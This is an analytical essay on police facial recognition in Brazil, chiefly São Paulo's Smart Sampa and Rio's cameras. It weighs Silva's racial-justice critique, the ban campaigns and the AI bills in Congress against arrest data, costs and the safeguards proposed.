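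The share of arrests for trafficking has also fallen, from almost one in four in the 2019 study to one in ten (235 of 2,351) in the two reports. About half of the arrests in the reports are in a miscellaneous category that includes unpaid child support, traffic offences and illegal weapons.

The Star's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026) reports that Smart Sampa had caught 3,000 fugitives and nearly 4,000 people in the act of committing a crime. Who ends up in the second group depends on where the cameras are and whom their operators choose to watch, rather than on a watch list alone.

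Silva makes a similar point about crime maps, which direct patrols to places where police have already recorded crime, leading them to record more there. But São Paulo's cameras are not concentrated in its poorest areas. The west, which includes some of the richest neighbourhoods, has 11,037 cameras, and the far more populous east has 8,159.

Rio's cameras have gone to both rich and poor districts. The first were in Copacabana, a beach district that Nunes said in 2022 the authorities had been closing off to young Black men from the outskirts for decades. Military police later used the violence in Jacarezinho, a favela where a 2021 police raid killed 27 civilians, to justify expanding the system, Brasil de Fato reported. Nunes sees racism in both choices. He may be right, but since he makes the same claim about such different districts, it needs evidence about who gets stopped there. He did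 say that 63 per cent of the people police stop in Rio are Black. Black people make up a little over half of the city's residents.

### From slave branding to the watch list

Silva sees these patterns as part of a much longer history. Mbembe describes racism as a technology that lets a state divide people into those it protects and those it may kill or leave to die. Silva argues that software now helps make that division. His concept of algorithmic necropolitics covers neglect as well as violence, so he discusses facial recognition and hospital software in the same chapter.

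The chapter opens with Marcus Vinícius, a 14-year-old whom police shot during an operation in Rio's Maré favelas. As he lay dying, he asked his mother if the police hadn't seen his school clothes. No algorithm was involved in his death. Silva argues that police had already classified a Black boy in a favela as a target, and that nothing he wore could change this.

Silva draws on the sociologist Simone Browne's book *Dark Matters* (2015) for the history of such classification. Slave traders burned marks into people's skin to show which empire had trafficked them, and slaveholders added their own. In Brazil, an F for *fugido* marked a runaway. Browne argues that branding anticipated the way passports, identity documents and credit databases now sort people. She also describes how newspaper notices for runaways turned white readers into a community of lookouts.

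Silva adds that in Brazil, enslaved people had to carry a lantern or a note from their owner to move around town after curfew, and later generations carried proof of employment to avoid arrest for vagrancy. He says new tools keep serving this old purpose because of what Benjamin calls the carceral imagination.

The comparison is strongest for the runaway notice, which, like a watch list, circulated a person's description so that strangers could identify them. But slaveholders used the notices to enforce ownership of a human being, while police use a warrant to carry out a judge's order, in a case that may involve murder or unpaid child support.

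The link between facial recognition and death is indirect. An alert sends armed police to confront someone they believe is a criminal, which is dangerous even when the match is correct, given how many Black people police kill. However, Silva's chapter contains no case in which someone died after an alert.

### Money that could have gone elsewhere

Silva also objects that the cameras use up money Black Brazilians need for other things, which would still apply if the cameras were perfectly accurate. Nunes, who has contrasted the spending with the lack of sewers, says in O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) that CESeC's later research found misuse of public money.

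Smart Sampa's 2023 contract cost 9.8 million reais a month. At that price, the city spent about 49,000 reais for each of the 1,198 warrant arrests in the second report. This figure overstates the cost of an arrest, because the programme also looks for missing people and stolen vehicles and helps police catch people in the act. The contract's annual cost, about 118 million reais, comes to roughly 10 reais per resident, which would not transform anyone's living conditions.

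The argument is stronger for a small, poor town, where a camera contract can take up much more of the budget. It is also stronger when the town spends its own money, because the mayor can choose between cameras and drains. A grant from the National Public Security Fund has to go on security, so the realistic alternative to cameras is a different kind of policing.

### Whether the fault lies in the cameras or the warrants

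A defender of facial recognition could accept that Brazilian justice is selective and still want the cameras. They could argue that a judge has ordered the arrest of each person on the watch list, so enforcing a valid warrant is lawful whoever it names, and that the remedy for unjust warrants is to change policing and sentencing. The Prefeitura de São Paulo stresses that arrests follow only after police confirm the person's identity and an active warrant. Ferreira and colleagues, the Rio police officers, argue that in public security the collective interest comes before individual rights.

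The case is strongest for serious crimes. The 1,198 people in São Paulo's second report included 38 wanted for homicide, 20 for robberies that ended in death and 28 for rape. Leaving them free would endanger Black residents along with everyone else.

Silva's chapter supports several arguments that accurate recognition would still cause harm. A warrant doesn't establish guilt, and 292,000 people were in prison without a conviction at the time of the 2016 survey. Almost half of them had waited more than 90 days. Faster arrests put more people in that position. Some warrants in the register are also no longer valid. In the same six months in São Paulo, police took 88 people to a station on warrants that had already lapsed, more than twice the 36 taken in because of a doubtful face match. Half of the 88 cases concerned child support.

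Silva also wants society to examine records of discriminatory decisions before anyone feeds them into automated systems. Sentencing reform may take decades, while a city can install thousands of cameras in a year. Telling critics to fix the courts first would therefore let police enforce the existing warrants more efficiently in the meantime.

This reply would be an equally strong objection to extra patrols or a telephone tip line that caught the same people. It is also much weaker for a murder warrant than for a trafficking case based on a few grams of marijuana and a police officer's word.

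## The campaign for a ban and the case for regulation

Silva has supported a ban since at least March 2022, when he signed Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais de reconhecimento* (2022), an open letter against facial recognition in public security. He signed as an individual and gave his Mozilla fellowship as his affiliation. Ação Educativa, where he was a technology adviser, signed separately, as did Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups to which he belonged.

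The letter sets out the case for the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take my face out of your sights"). Horrara Moreira, a lawyer and researcher, coordinated the campaign and spoke for it in the press. Silva's only known role was signing the letter, so he endorsed its arguments but may not have written them.

### What Silva asked Congress to do

In May 2022 Silva spoke to a commission of jurists who were preparing an AI law. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Comissão de Juristas responsável por subsidiar elaboração de substitutivo sobre inteligência artificial* (2022), he urged them to discuss a "ban and reactive moratorium" on technologies such as facial recognition and biometrics in public space. He did not explain what "reactive" meant. His request was less strict than the letter he had signed two months earlier, whose signatories reject a moratorium as insufficient.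 Jamila Venturini of the Latin American group Derechos Digitales had just told the commission that the UN's human rights chief favoured a moratorium, and Silva may have wanted to leave both options open.

Silva made a firmer request at a Senate hearing in October 2023, where he asked senators to add facial recognition in public space to the uses that the AI bill would forbid as an unacceptable risk (Senado Federal, *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). His slides, *Inteligência Artificial Responsável*, also list emotion recognition, predictive policing and software that tracks workers' behaviour. His proposal on facial recognition goes further than the campaign's, because it would cover private cameras on a shopping street as well as police cameras.

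Silva told the senators that he was a great enthusiast of AI and had used image-analysis software in the private sector for marketing and file management. He also praised the bill's general approach, but argued that Brazil needs stricter rules than the European Union because it has more poverty, more police violence and weaker courts. *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil* (Silva and Silva, 2024), an introduction he wrote with Fernanda dos Santos Rodrigues Silva, put facial recognition in public space first among the AI harms that the Brazilian press had recorded.

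### Why the campaign rejects a moratorium

The coalition launched the campaign in June 2022 at the Brazilian Internet Forum, Moreira told Brasil de Fato (2023). She said its members had concluded that there was no safe way to use the technology in Brazil. About 50 organisations signed the letter, from the international group Access Now to an association of women street vendors in Recife.

The campaign demands a ban only in public security, meaning police work to keep order and protect people and property, so the ban would not cover facial recognition in banks or phones. A footnote mentions that Brazilian legal thinking separates public security from criminal prosecution, so it is unclear whether the ban would stop a detective from searching for a face after a crime, as police did in Detroit.

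Several of the reasons in the letter concern how police use the technology now, including false matches, high costs and contracts that companies keep secret. A government could in principle fix each of these, so they justify a moratorium at most. The signatories want a ban because they believe that constant, indiscriminate surveillance violates people's rights even if the software never makes a mistake. They argue that it treats everyone as a suspect and may frighten people away from protests. They add that making the software equally accurate for every group would make minorities easier to track.

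The letter's argument overlaps with Silva's argument about accurate systems, but in the letter the harm falls on everyone who passes a camera, while in his chapter it falls mainly on the people whom the cameras help to imprison. Silva also made the broader argument in 2023, when he told senators that facial recognition in public space could erode the whole population's rights.

The letter is more convincing if the system keeps the faces of people who trigger no alert, because police can then work out later where almost anyone has been. If the system deletes them within seconds, it is hard to see a serious violation in the scan alone, and a law could require deletion. The signatories correctly write that no technical or legal protection can eliminate the threat completely, but the same is true of police guns and wiretaps. They are more persuasive when they warn that a government could turn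 the cameras against particular groups. A deletion rule offers little protection against this, because the same government could repeal it with the cameras already in place.

Moreira (2022) relies more on errors and cost in *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, the campaign's guide for lawyers. She writes that only 3.6 per cent of 903 alerts in Bahia in 2019 led to warrants. That is about 33 people, the number of arrests in the headline about the Feira de Santana festival, so she is probably describing that event. The other 870 alerts were not necessarily false matches, because police often fail to find the person, as in central Rio.

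She also gives London's error rate as 81 per cent, while Silva gives 63 per cent for the same trials. Her figure appears to include every alert that did not end in a confirmed match. Silva's figure includes only completed identity checks, so it better measures wrongful stops.

### A model bill for states and cities

#SaiDaMinhaCara ("Get out of my face") is a separate campaign, although the groups overlap. CESeC ran it with the digital-rights group Coding Rights, the consumer institute IDEC, the research network Lavits and MediaLab, a laboratory at Rio's federal university. All five had also signed the open letter. They wrote a model bill and offered it to state and city legislators, 50 of whom filed versions in 12 states and the Federal District on 21 June 2022, Brasil de Fato reported.

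Pablo Nunes of CESeC said the bills focused on public spaces because the groups saw the most potential violations there. São Paulo's version, PL 385/2022, would forbid public authorities to buy, possess or use facial recognition, or to hire anyone else to run it. Its three sponsors came from left-wing parties.

The bill has not stopped facial recognition in São Paulo, where both the state police and the state capital were using it in 2026. The wave of bills did not slow its spread elsewhere either. CESeC/DPU's *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025) counted 337 active projects in Brazil, and Nunes's count had reached 442 by September 2025.

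*Para quais rostos as câmeras apontam?* compares the two campaigns with a third, Sem Câmera na Minha Cara ("No camera in my face"). It finds that the three cooperate and use similar methods but work mainly online. This makes it hard to reach people who are seldom online, including some of the cameras' main targets. Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira has had more success with privacy advocates abroad. EPIC (2024), an American privacy organisation, gave it an international award in Brussels.

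### The dispute over Smart Sampa

São Paulo's city government gave the campaign a concrete target in August 2022, when it opened a public consultation on Smart Sampa. The city wanted 20,000 new cameras by 2024, at an estimated cost of 70 million reais a year. It had suspended an earlier network of 3,500 cameras in 2021 after critics called it ineffective.

In its *Nota de repúdio à Plataforma de Videomonitoramento Smart Sampa*, published that November, the Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira campaign objected to the tender. The system could store face images with the date, time and address, and would combine this information with health, education, traffic and police databases. Together these features could turn a search for fugitives into a record of where everyone goes, which is the danger the open letter warns about.

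The tender also provided for tracking "suspicious" people by their movements, activities and characteristics such as colour and face. Using colour to decide who looks suspicious would build racial profiling into the system, even though colour can help police find a suspect whom a witness has described. The campaign quoted a police officer from CESeC's research as saying that the person stopped is always the "suspicious element, standard colour".

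Mayor Ricardo Nunes called the technology efficient and said that municipal guards would also assess its results. The campaign asked in reply who would decide what counts as suspicious. A guard can compare a face with a photograph and reject a false match, but has no photograph to check when the system flags someone only for their behaviour.

The campaign asked the city to suspend the tender and hold public hearings. According to Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira, the policy research group Laboratório de Políticas Públicas e Internet complained to the city's audit court in March 2023, together with CESeC, the US-based Electronic Frontier Foundation and four Brazilian organisations. A judge suspended the tender in May, but an appeal court soon lifted the suspension.

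The city signed the contract in August for 9.8 million reais a month, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. The annual total is two-thirds more than the estimate, which the campaign had already called absurd. Silva's comments in the same article do not mention Smart Sampa.

Smart Sampa has since led to thousands of arrests. According to the city's second report, police took one person to a station over a doubtful face match for every 33 they arrested on warrants. These figures make it hard to dismiss the system as useless, as the campaign did before it existed, though the report's count may not include people whom guards stopped, checked and released in the street. The campaign's worries about stored data have held up better, since The Brazilian Report described in 2026 how poorly the city protected access to the network.

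### What the bills in Congress would allow

The jurists who heard Silva in 2022 produced a draft that the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced the next year as bill PL 2338/2023. It would have let police use continuous biometric identification in public places only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it for an individual case. The case also had to involve a missing person, a victim, a crime in progress or an offence with a maximum sentence of more than two years. Congress had passed no such law, so the draft would have worked as a moratorium.

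A temporary Senate committee then revised the bill, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Before the committee voted, Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes presented his text as a balance between fundamental rights and technological development. The full Senate passed the bill in December 2024.

The Senate's version forbids real-time biometric identification in public places, with several exceptions. Police may use it in a criminal investigation with a judge's prior approval, to look for victims and missing people, and to catch someone in the act of a sufficiently serious crime. They may also use it to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants. Brazilian watch lists consist mostly of people with warrants, so the exception for warrants would let police continue much as they do now.

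Silva had asked for stricter rules than Europe's, but on this point the Senate chose looser ones. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, allows police to use live facial recognition to search for a suspect only in cases of listed serious crimes, and normally only after a judge or independent authority approves. The Senate's exception for warrants sets no minimum level of seriousness, so it would seem to cover a parent wanted for unpaid child support.

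The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, where Nunes argued before a committee in September 2025 that facial recognition creates false suspicions, overburdens the police and does not help prevent crime. Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara pode votar projeto sobre reconhecimento facial na próxima semana* (2026) reported on 10 July that deputies might vote the following week on a separate bill on the technology. The agenda also included six provisional measures.

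Meanwhile, the Ministry of Justice has set its own rules in Ordinance 961 of 2025. Lannes and Furuya examine whether existing state and city systems comply with it in *Portaria MJSP nº961/2025 e o reconhecimento facial no Brasil*. An ordinance offers less lasting protection than a law because a later minister can revoke it without Congress's approval.

### Which safeguards would answer Silva's objections

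People who favour regulation often accept much of the campaign's criticism. Ramalho, a member of São Paulo state's audit court, calls Bahia's arrests promising in *Vigiar e punir, com transparência e responsabilidade*, but acknowledges that false matches fall disproportionately on Black people and residents of poor outskirts. He points out that no clear rules govern how long police may keep images, who audits the systems or who answers for abuse. He wants Congress to pass a law that requires transparency, protects the images and prevents racial prejudice in identifications. Such a law would address Silva's argument about errors, but not his argument that correct identifications can enforce racially selective warrants.

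At the 2023 Senate hearing, Carlos Eduardo Sobral, an intelligence coordinator at the Ministry of Justice, argued that police need AI because organised crime will certainly use it. He wanted controls, audits and a traceable record of use, with a person making the final decision. His argument applies better to online fraud than to street cameras, since a fugitive walking through a station isn't using AI. Sobral also conceded that there was little evidence yet that facial recognition was useful, although governments have reported thousands of arrests since then.

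Rony Vainzof, of São Paulo's industry federation, told the same hearing that the law should set criteria and let each sector assess its own risks. A hospital may well understand its software better than a legislator does, but this approach would also let the police judge their own live facial recognition system, a decision Silva wanted Congress to make.

São Paulo already requires police to confirm a warrant before an arrest, but that check comes too late to prevent a wrongful stop and does not address selective warrants. Requiring a judge to approve each use of the cameras, as the jurists' draft did, would do more, because it would probably shorten the watch list and so reduce false matches. But the draft would still have allowed searches for people accused of drug trafficking, which carries a sentence of five to 15 years. To address Silva's second argument, a law would have to limit the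 cameras to crimes such as murder and rape. Limiting the list to homicide, rape and robbery ending in death would eliminate about 93 per cent of the warrant arrests in São Paulo's second report.

Human checks help most when they come before the stop. Moreira's guide describes the case of a woman in Rio whom police took to a station in 2019 after the system gave a 70 per cent match with a convicted murderer. The murderer was already in prison, and a check of prison records before the stop should have shown this. Police released the woman only after her family brought her identity document.

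Human review does not guarantee that errors will be caught. In 2021 police in Piauí arrested José Domingos Leitão, a 52-year-old bricklayer, because a face search in the Federal District had wrongly identified him as a card fraudster. He spent three days in custody before the police admitted the mistake. Even perfect review would not address selectivity in policing.

Audits and published error rates would at least reduce the guesswork. Nunes said in 2022 that the police forces CESeC had questioned did not count how many people they identified correctly or wrongly, or even how many they stopped. The open letter's signatories want the systems shut down, but they also demand that governments publish spending, error rates and the characteristics of the people stopped and arrested.

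Publishing error rates protects people only if a high rate has consequences. A law could require police to switch a system off when false matches exceed a set limit, rather than leave the decision to a government under public pressure, as happened in Sergipe. Auditors who also knew the racial make-up of the watch list could tell whether the cameras widen the racial disparity in the warrants, but reducing that disparity would require changes in policing and the courts.

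Silva's 2023 slides describe a stricter form of regulation for high-risk AI systems that Congress does not ban. Anyone who wanted to use such a system on a large scale would first have to show that it does not violate rights and that they can control the harm. At present, Brazilian cities can install facial recognition and leave researchers to look for mistakes afterwards. A supplier with good software might meet Silva's test on false matches, but it has no control over whom the police investigate or whom judges order them to arrest.
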